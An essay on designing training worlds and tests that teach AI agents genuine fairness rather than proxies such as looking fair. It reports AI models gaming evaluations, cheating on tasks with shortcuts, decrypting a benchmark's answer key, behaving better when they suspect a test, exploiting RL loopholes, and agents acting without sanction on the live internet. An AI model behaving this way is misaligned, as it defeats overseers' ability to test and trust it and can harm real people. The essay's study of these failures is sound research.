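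These results support the idea that good conduct learned in some situations can carry over to others. They do not show which motive carried over, because tests of good behavior are also graded, and a model that tries to please graders could improve on them too. The method that Højmark and colleagues used could help answer this if researchers taught copies of the improved model that graders now prefer flattery to truth, then checked whether the copies stayed truthful.

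### Looking fair

Children also learn fairness from adults who watch and respond to what they do, and some of what they learn is how to look fair. In *Children Develop a Veil of Fairness*, Shaw, Montinari and colleagues (2012) gave children aged six to eight two erasers each and told them that an absent child also had two. The experimenter then brought in a fifth eraser and asked whether to give it to the participant or throw it away. Throwing it away kept the numbers equal but was not generous, because nobody else could have the eraser. When all the erasers were in plain view, 80% of the children chose to throw it away.

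Other children got one eraser from the experimenter and a second from an assistant, who told them to keep it secret. The experimenter seemed to think these children had one eraser too few, so accepting another would look like making things equal. Only 25% had the extra eraser thrown away. When the same deception could benefit an absent child instead, 60% had it thrown away.

The secrecy might have encouraged the children to be sneaky, so a second experiment left it out. The experimenter put the erasers inside envelopes, so that a child could claim to have lost count. The proportion who threw the extra eraser away fell from 85% to 45%. The children had probably not lost count, because when the extra eraser would have gone to another child, 80% still threw it away. This also suggests that many of them preferred equal numbers when they lost nothing by it. Each group in these two experiments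 had only 20 children, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

A third experiment offered 566 Italian children aged six to eleven a good prize and a dull one. They could take the prize they wanted or flip a coin in private and report the result. Older children chose the coin more often than younger ones (53.2% compared with 36.9%). But 62.2% of those who flipped said they had won, when a fair coin should give about 50%, and older children were no more honest than younger ones. Including the children who simply chose a prize, about 79% of the younger group and 75% of the older group ended up with the good one, so the older group's results were only slightly fairer even though they used a fair procedure much more often.

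If half of the children who flipped lost and every winner told the truth, the same numbers imply that about three-quarters of the losers reported honestly, though nobody else could see the coin. Shaw and colleagues suggest that some of the children who were fair in private may have suspected that the experimenters were somehow monitoring them.

(Questions about data in other papers by one of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, later led her collaborators to check their joint work. Many Co-Authors, the project that collected their answers, records that Gino did not collect data for any of these experiments.)

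### Not finding out

Adults can avoid feeling unfair by not learning how their choices affect other people. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), participants chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. When they could see both payoffs, 74% chose the equal split.

In another version, participants could see that they would get $6 or $5, but not what the stranger would get. There was an even chance that the stranger's payoffs were swapped, so that the $6 option was better for both. Participants could find out by clicking a button for free, but about 44% did not. Among those whose choice was between $6 for themselves with $1 for the stranger and $5 each, fewer than half chose the equal split. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the main result in a double-blind experiment that controlled for other explanations.

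A learning agent could discover the same trick if its guilt depends on what it knows. Suppose that on half of all mornings B has already eaten, so A can take eight berries without leaving B short. On the other mornings, taking eight leaves B three berries short, and A loses 6 points to guilt and keeps 2. Before choosing, A can check whether B has eaten.

If A checks, it takes eight when B has eaten and splits the berries when B is hungry, for an average of

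(8 + 5)/2 = 6.5

If A doesn't check and feels guilty only about harm it knows of, it can take eight every morning and earn 8. A then learns not to check, and stronger guilt would not change this. If A also feels guilty about harm it suspects, taking eight without checking earns 8 − 6/2 = 5 on average, so checking is worth 1.5 points a morning. The trigger for guilt therefore matters as much as its strength, because an agent that feels guilty about risking B's breakfast has a reason to find out whether B is hungry.

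This problem doesn't arise in the simplest berry field, because the program subtracts guilt regardless of what A knows. It is more likely in the richer versions of the proposal, where guilt comes from A's own appraisal of what it has done.

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, an essay that applies experiments on moral wriggle room to racial discrimination, observes that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when everyone around them shares it. Virtual agents trained in a world where they never check on one another would have few chances to correct such beliefs.

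### Whether human fairness is a proxy

Shaw and colleagues distinguish two explanations of why people act fairly. People may like fair outcomes and be willing to pay for them, much as they might for fancy wine, or they may want others to think they are fair. If people cared only about fair outcomes, it should not matter whether anyone was watching, and if they cared only about seeming fair, they should stop being fair as soon as nobody could find out. In the experiments, many people become less fair when they can hide their unfairness or avoid knowing about it, but others do not, so neither explanation fits the results on its own.

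Human fairness is therefore partly a proxy, and an agent that copies human behavior will copy that part too. Most records of fair behavior come from situations where someone was watching, even if only an experimenter. An agent trained to imitate the children who acted in plain view would learn to throw away the eraser, and might also learn that this is how to behave in front of an adult.

A better target would be the standard that people appeal to when they judge one another. People who hide unfairness usually know that it is unfair, just as a child who lies about the coin knows which result was fair. Language models already encode a lot of information about this standard, so finding it may be easier than getting an agent to follow it when nobody is checking.

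People's standards of fairness also differ. In a laboratory experiment at UniDistance, a Swiss university, researchers asked participants to state their moral views from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position they would end up in. Their later choices were less selfish but more polarized, because participants held opposing ideals, such as equality and efficiency. Reflection apparently removed some self-interest and made the real disagreement more visible. A designer who removed every proxy would still have to decide what the agent should do when defensible conceptions of fairness conflict.

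Partly superficial fairness may be enough for an artificial agent, as it seems to be for people, if the agent's partners can check what it did and take their business elsewhere. But people have receipts, audits and gossip largely because they don't rely on one another's private honesty, and these safeguards are suited to catching cheats of roughly human ability. An agent that knows much more than its partners could satisfy them all by giving each one half of what that partner thinks there is to share, even when there is more. A dishonest trader usually has some honest competitors, but if a company runs a million copies of that agent, they will probably all have the same weakness.

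The way people came to value fairness also offers some hope. Evolution may have favored fair people because others preferred to deal with them. In that case, it selected for a good reputation, and sincere concern for fairness was only a proxy for that. Some people now act on this concern even when it does nothing for their reputation. An agent rewarded only for looking fair could make the same kind of error and come to care about fairness itself. But if looking fair and being fair always go together in training, the reward would not make this any more likely than the agent coming to care only about looking fair.

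## What the training world and its tests would need

A proxy for fairness earns as much reward as fairness only while the two lead to the same actions in the training world. A designer can therefore build a scene for each proxy in which it leads to a different action than fairness would. But an agent can learn new proxies from these scenes, and some of the scenes work only as tests.

### Scenes that separate fairness from its proxies

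An agent that always divides equally does well wherever equal shares are fair, so the training world should vary work and need independently. Suppose B has done 20%, 50% or 80% of the picking and needs three, five or seven of the ten berries. Dividing equally, by work and by need all give B the same share in only one of the nine combinations, and three different shares in four.

Someone then has to decide what to reward on those four mornings. If B did 80% of the work and needs seven berries, A could defend giving B eight, seven or five, but not three. A designer who didn't want to impose one idea of fairness could reward all three defensible amounts equally, but A would then learn to give five, because that leaves the most for A.

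Swapping the agents' roles exposes this habit. Suppose A divides ten berries once after doing 20% of the work and once after doing 80%, with both agents equally hungry. If A divides by work, it keeps two berries and then eight, for a total of ten. If it divides equally, it keeps five each time, again for a total of ten. If it picks whichever principle suits it, it keeps five and then eight, and the three extra berries measure its bias. However, the test detects only inconsistency, so it would miss an agent that gave everything to whoever had picked more, because that agent would also keep ten in total.

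Some partners must never find out that A cheated them, to rule out the possibility that A has learned only to keep partners from complaining. For example, A might pay B for a day's work in grain, using a scale that reads too high. B goes home content, so the penalty has to come from an inspector or from the program, which records the true weight. If the inspector always comes, A may learn only that cheating gets discovered. A can get around a program that only compares weights by paying in damp grain, because the water adds weight.

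Other partners must be unable to retaliate or repay, like a sick traveler who asks A for water and will leave the valley for good tomorrow. As argued earlier, something besides these partners' reactions has to reward A for treating them well. If everyone helpless in the training world is lying down or crying, A may learn to respond to those signs instead of to helplessness itself. Some of them should look healthy and cheerful, like a newcomer who can't read the contract A is offering.

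An agent can also keep its guilt low by not finding out whom it harms. In the earlier example, checking whether B had eaten was worth 1.5 points to an agent that felt guilty about suspected harm. Such an agent should give up one point to check, so if it refuses to give up even a tenth of a point, it is probably avoiding the knowledge. But an obvious chance to check hints that someone may be affected, and moral sensitivity means noticing this without a hint. Some scenes should therefore keep the affected people out of sight. For example, A digs a ditch to water its bushes, and the ditch slowly dries up the well of a family it has never met, half a day's walk downstream.

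That harm also arrives late, so an agent can't prevent it just by avoiding upsetting anyone today. If rewards lose a tenth of their value with each day's delay, 6 points of guilt 20 days away count for about 0.7 points now, less than one extra berry. An agent trained this way would learn to prefer slow harm to quick harm. The program could apply the penalty as soon as A digs the ditch, but only for harms that the designer has foreseen. For models that work on long tasks, OpenAI recommends tests as long as the tasks in real use. It also recommends checking what outcome a series of actions is leading toward, as well as whether each action is allowed.

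Looking fair is the hardest proxy to train away, because the obvious training scene is one that nobody observes. Suppose A divides the berries alone in a locked storeroom. If the program rewards sharing there, a simple agent will learn to share, but a more sophisticated one may conclude that something is watching the storeroom too. If the program doesn't reward sharing there, A will learn to be greedy whenever it is alone. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers trained language models in four games with loopholes, including one in which the models could comply in some contexts and not in others. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Scenes without observers are therefore safer to use for testing, with A's learning switched off, than for training.

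Finally, designers should keep whole kinds of unfairness out of training. They could train A on unequal shares, false weights and broken promises, then test it on rigged lotteries and on taking credit for someone else's work. If A refuses to rig a draw when it never saw a rigged draw in training, it has learned something broader than a list of offenses. But a language model has already read about rigged lotteries, so designers need to compare its score with that of the same model before training. The test also becomes less reliable if designers use it to select agents, for example by training fifty and keeping the one with the best score. And designers can't hold back a kind of unfairness that they haven't thought of.

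### Whether variety teaches agents to seek reward

All of these scenes make training more varied, and *Physics of RL* predicts that varied reinforcement learning favors reward-seeking. Some evidence from real training supports this. OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning across diverse environments went on, o3 and later models reasoned more about their own situation, including how they were being assessed. That training was meant to improve capabilities rather than conduct, so the finding is only indirect evidence about lessons in fairness.

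Going back to narrow training would not help, because "leave five berries" would survive it. But variety needs at least two additions.

One safeguard is to make the grader's mistakes hard to predict, so that pleasing the grader earns no more than fairness. Suppose three graders have different blind spots, and A cannot tell which will score a given morning. A trick that fools one grader earns 2 extra points with that grader but loses 2 points with either of the others. The trick therefore loses two-thirds of a point on average, so A has no reason to learn it. This fails if all three have the same blind spot, which is likely if they are copies of one AI model.

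The designers should also check regularly what A is trying to do. Højmark and colleagues point out that teaching copies of a model opposite beliefs could be used to measure many dispositions besides reward-seeking, especially when a model might recognize an ordinary test. One copy of A could be trained on documents saying that the graders care who did the work, and another on documents saying that the villagers do. If A sides with the graders more strongly than it did a month ago, its designers should return to an earlier version and change the training. They should not penalize A for failing the check, because it might then learn to pass the check without changing what it is trying to do.

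### Cannell's simulated worlds

Cannell's essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* avoids the storeroom problem by keeping the judges' scores out of the agents' training. A simbox, or simulation sandbox, is a sealed virtual world for testing agent designs. Its designers steer agents into situations where one agent's choice matters a great deal to the others. People watch from outside and score the choices, and programs trained on those scores judge further cases. The agents never receive the scores and do not know that the judges exist, so they cannot learn to please the judges.

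The simplest simbox could be a text adventure run by a language model, and a later one might resemble Minecraft. Agents would have to cooperate and compete to survive. Cannell also wants the world to contain magic as a substitute for technology. Magic would test agents' inventiveness by giving them a difficult puzzle that is useful to solve, and a spell could stand in for a nuclear weapon without anyone learning how to build a real one.

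In the most ambitious version, one agent eventually wins enough power to decide everyone's fate. It can either die to bring the other agents back to life and give them lasting power, or rule forever while they stay dead. Cannell would also copy the other agents out of several finished worlds and ask them which world they would like to live in.

The winner's choice tests altruism, but an agent could sacrifice itself at the end after years of dividing things unfairly. The losers' choice would reveal more about fairness, particularly if they had to choose a world without knowing whose place in it they would get.

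None of this works if the agents think their life is a test. Cannell gives the example of an agent that expects a reward in the afterlife and so has a selfish reason to behave well. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be fair or selfish. A fair agent shares 95% of the time. A selfish one shares 20% of the time when it thinks nobody is judging it, and 95% of the time when it thinks somebody is. If the agent doesn't expect to be judged, seeing it share once raises the probability that it is fair from 50% to about 83%. If it expects to be judged, the probability stays at 50% however many times it shares.

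Cannell therefore wants worlds whose religions have no god who judges altruism. If agents come to believe in an afterlife anyway, admission could depend on something unrelated to altruism, as in the Aztec paradise for people killed by lightning or drowning. The agents should also know nothing about computers and live their whole lives among people who have no word for a simulation. Cannell thinks intelligence would not make up for this ignorance. If John von Neumann had grown up in a village in 400 BCE, he might at best have become someone like Pythagoras or Plato.

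*Blog post review*, a critique of the essay, calls the idea promising but expresses doubt that anyone will have enough computing power to make the worlds realistic. A small village may be enough to reveal a psychopath, but seeing how an agent treats outsiders requires a larger society. A world with few resources might also make an agent look less ambitious than it would be in ours.

Cannell's conditions also rule out current language models, which were trained on text about simulations and safety tests, quite possibly including Cannell's essay. A designer who starts from a language model gets a ready-made concept of unfairness but loses the ignorance of simulations and testing that makes a simbox informative.

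### Models that recognize tests

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that language models could already distinguish tests from real use well above chance in 2025, at least when researchers asked them to. Models have since improved at this, and some now mention it less often. The paper cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, which asked two Anthropic models after each interaction whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but Opus 4.5 raised the possibility unprompted 11.0% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%. A designer who only searched the models' written reasoning for the word "test" would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

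Models' internal activity also contains information about whether a prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers trained on that activity, to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. In all six models, the best probe would rank a random test prompt above a random real one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months.

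Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified which web research test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A model could do the same with a fairness test whose answer key is published.

The effect on behavior is less consistent. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an accidental flaw, so its good behavior in obvious traps poorly predicted its behavior elsewhere.

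Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results considerably, and giving it a false purpose made them considerably worse.

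These results complicate Cannell's view that an agent looks better than it is when it expects to be judged. A model may take eight berries if it interprets the berry scene as a test of bargaining, or give away seven if it interprets the scene as a test of generosity. Neither choice reveals how it would treat a neighbor. Designers could at least present the same division as a negotiation, a puzzle and an ordinary chore, then see whether B's share changes.

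Developers do not always publish enough to judge how a model's behavior changes when it treats a situation as a test. In 43% of the behavioral audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those of Opus 5.5, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was doing this and that it had shaped one of the model's choices. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

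### Existing worlds

DeepMind's Melting Pot is a good way to test agents among strangers. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 test scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes the method. Researchers train a population of agents in a game, then put some of them into the same game with players they did not train with. An agent that has only learned to get along with its training partners should do badly.

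The 2021 paper suggests that doing well requires understanding trust, generosity and deception, among other things, but a swindler understands these too. Melting Pot scores agents by the reward they earn, so an agent that cheated a trusting stranger could do very well. The game's physical setting also stays the same between training and testing, so the tests can't include unfamiliar kinds of unfairness. The method would suit the proposal better if agents were scored by people who knew what each player had contributed, needed and been promised.

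BridgeWorld, the simulation in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022), is closer to the proposal because its agents can learn from one another's praise and blame. It has 100 agents on a central island, with bridges to four others. Food grows on one island at a time, and anyone crossing a bridge has a 10% chance of falling into the water. The agents face three dilemmas: whether to tell others where the food is, whether to rescue someone who is drowning and whether to feed someone who begs. Each agent has three numbers between −1 and 1, one each for honesty, courage and generosity, which determine what it does and change with experience.

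After 1,000 rounds, agents rewarded for selfishness had an average death rate of 3.04. The rate was 2.45 for agents that did not learn, 2.22 for those that learned from praise and blame, and 1.84 for those whose reward combined selfish and selfless aims. The advantage of praise and blame over no learning was smaller than the typical variation between runs without learning, so it may be due to chance.

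The rescue rule helps explain why praise did so little. Each time an agent falls in, the strength of the current is a random number from −1 to 1, and a rescue succeeds with probability

(1 − current)/2

If the rescue fails, both agents drown, so an attempt saves more lives than it loses, on average, only when the current's strength is below 0. If all strengths are equally likely, agents that attempt only those rescues save an average of one life for every four calls for help. Agents that always jump in lose as many lives as they save. But the other agents in BridgeWorld sincerely praise every rescue attempt, even hopeless ones, so their praise pushes courage past the most useful level. Stenseke also blames the result partly on recklessness.

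BridgeWorld does not test moral sensitivity, because the program connects each situation to the relevant virtue. A drowning agent always calls for help, and the program always routes the call to courage. Stenseke acknowledges that judging a society by its death rate ignores equality and justice. A society in which a few agents owned all the food could score well if they kept the others alive.

In a newer simulation, *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) used language models to play a prehistoric band of eight hunter-gatherers. Two were prompted to help everyone, two to help those who reciprocate, two to help only their family and two to care only about themselves. The agents could hunt, gather, share food, talk, rob, fight and have children, who inherited their parents' moral type. The table shows how many runs had living members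 of each type after 80 steps.

| Setting | Runs | Help everyone | Help those who reciprocate | Help family | Help only themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Four runs are too few to show a real difference between surviving twice and surviving three times. But across all 20 runs, agents that helped everyone survived in 12, and selfish agents survived in only four. When food was scarce, the selfish agents treated each other as rivals and attacked. When moral types were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a helpful agent for a selfish one. Agents that helped everyone avoided this mistake because they did not need to judge other agents.

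These results are a reason not to use survival as the reward. With plentiful food, it would mostly favor agents that look after their own family, partly at the expense of others. The simulation also provides no evidence about how to teach morality, because the agents' morals came from a prompt and a separate step reminded them to follow it. Another model could identify an agent's type from its behavior 89% of the time, which mainly shows that the agents followed their instructions. That would be useful for creating partners in a training world, which needs some who cheat and some who favor their relatives. It should not always be obvious who they are.

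### Evidence from inside the agent

A fair agent and an agent that wants to please the grader could both pass every test described so far, so researchers would also need to look inside A. They could train a probe to distinguish fair from unfair divisions of berries, then test it, without retraining it, on scenes about water jars and mended fences. If the probe is right 95% of the time about berries but only half the time about the other scenes, it has not found an idea of unfairness that covers them all.

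A probe that works in every scene may still be detecting something other than cheating, such as B's mood. The researchers need scenes in which cheating and the things that usually go with it occur separately.

| Scene | B loses out | B is upset | Someone cheated B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trader sells B a cracked jar and B finds out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A trader sells B a cracked jar and B hasn't noticed | Yes | No | Yes |
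| Frost cracks B's jar | Yes | Yes | No |
| B gets a fair share but wanted everything | No | Yes | No |

A probe for unfairness should respond to both of the trader's sales and to neither of the other scenes.

Even then, the probe shows only that the information is present. A may know that it is cheating B and do it anyway. To find out whether the information affects A's choice, researchers could suppress the pattern while A divides the berries, much as Sofroniew and colleagues amplified emotion vectors in Claude. If B's share falls, A was using the pattern to be fair, but if it rises, A may have been using the pattern to spot a chance to exploit B. Suppressing random patterns of the same size would help show whether any disturbance has the same effect.

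An agent that aims to please the grader would pass this test too, because it uses its idea of unfairness to work out what the grader will reward. To distinguish it from a fair agent, the researchers would have to suppress the agent's representation of being graded and leave its idea of unfairness unchanged. A fair agent should then keep sharing, while a reward-seeker should have less reason to. This second test depends on finding the right pattern for "being graded", which a capable model may represent in several ways. No published experiment appears to have combined these tests for fairness, though each uses methods that researchers already apply to language models.

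### From simulated partners to people

Premise 5 is that what A learns in a simulation carries over to real people. Research on test recognition mostly concerns models that recognize a simulation, but a model can also mistake real people for part of one. This may have happened in the AISI tests of July 2026. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts. AISI is uncertain to what extent Mythos 5 recognized that it was acting against real people.

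Raising an agent in a virtual world could make this mistake more likely. An agent that has met ten million simulated partners and no real ones has good reason to think the next one is simulated too. Cannell's agents have never heard of simulations, but they would have to learn about them before doing much useful work among people.

The alternative is to train A to act the same way whether or not it thinks its partner is real. Similarly, as cheema notes, Anthropic's constitution for Claude encourages it to behave consistently when it suspects a test, and to act as if the consequences may be real. This is reasonable even if nobody owes fairness to a character in a video game, because A cannot reliably tell whether its partner is real. Cheating a person because they seemed simulated does real harm, which is worse than losing a few berries by being fair to a program.

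People are also harder to read than simulated partners. A scripted B gets angry only about things its designer thought of, whereas a real employee may thank the manager who gave him the worst shift, then complain bitterly to his wife. A commenter on *Blog post review* argued that tests like Cannell's need humanlike partners, and that creating them would require copying human minds into computers. Language models weaken this objection because they can play a resentful employee quite convincingly. But if A is also built on a language model, it and its partner will have been trained on much the same text, so they may both miss grievances that people seldom write about.

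Even good simulations may not predict real behavior well. Anthropic, which also replayed its models' incidents in simulated environments, describes how hard it is to build tests that predict real-world behavior. OpenAI, however, turned real failures of its long-running models into tests and found that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in use. This is some of the best evidence that lessons from artificial situations can carry over to real ones, although it concerns models staying within their limits rather than fairness.

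A designer could apply the same approach to fairness by letting A divide small things among real people, such as weekend shifts or time on a shared machine, with a person able to overrule it. Each justified complaint would become a new scene in the training world. But people who don't know they were cheated don't complain, so someone would also have to check a random sample of the divisions that nobody complained about.
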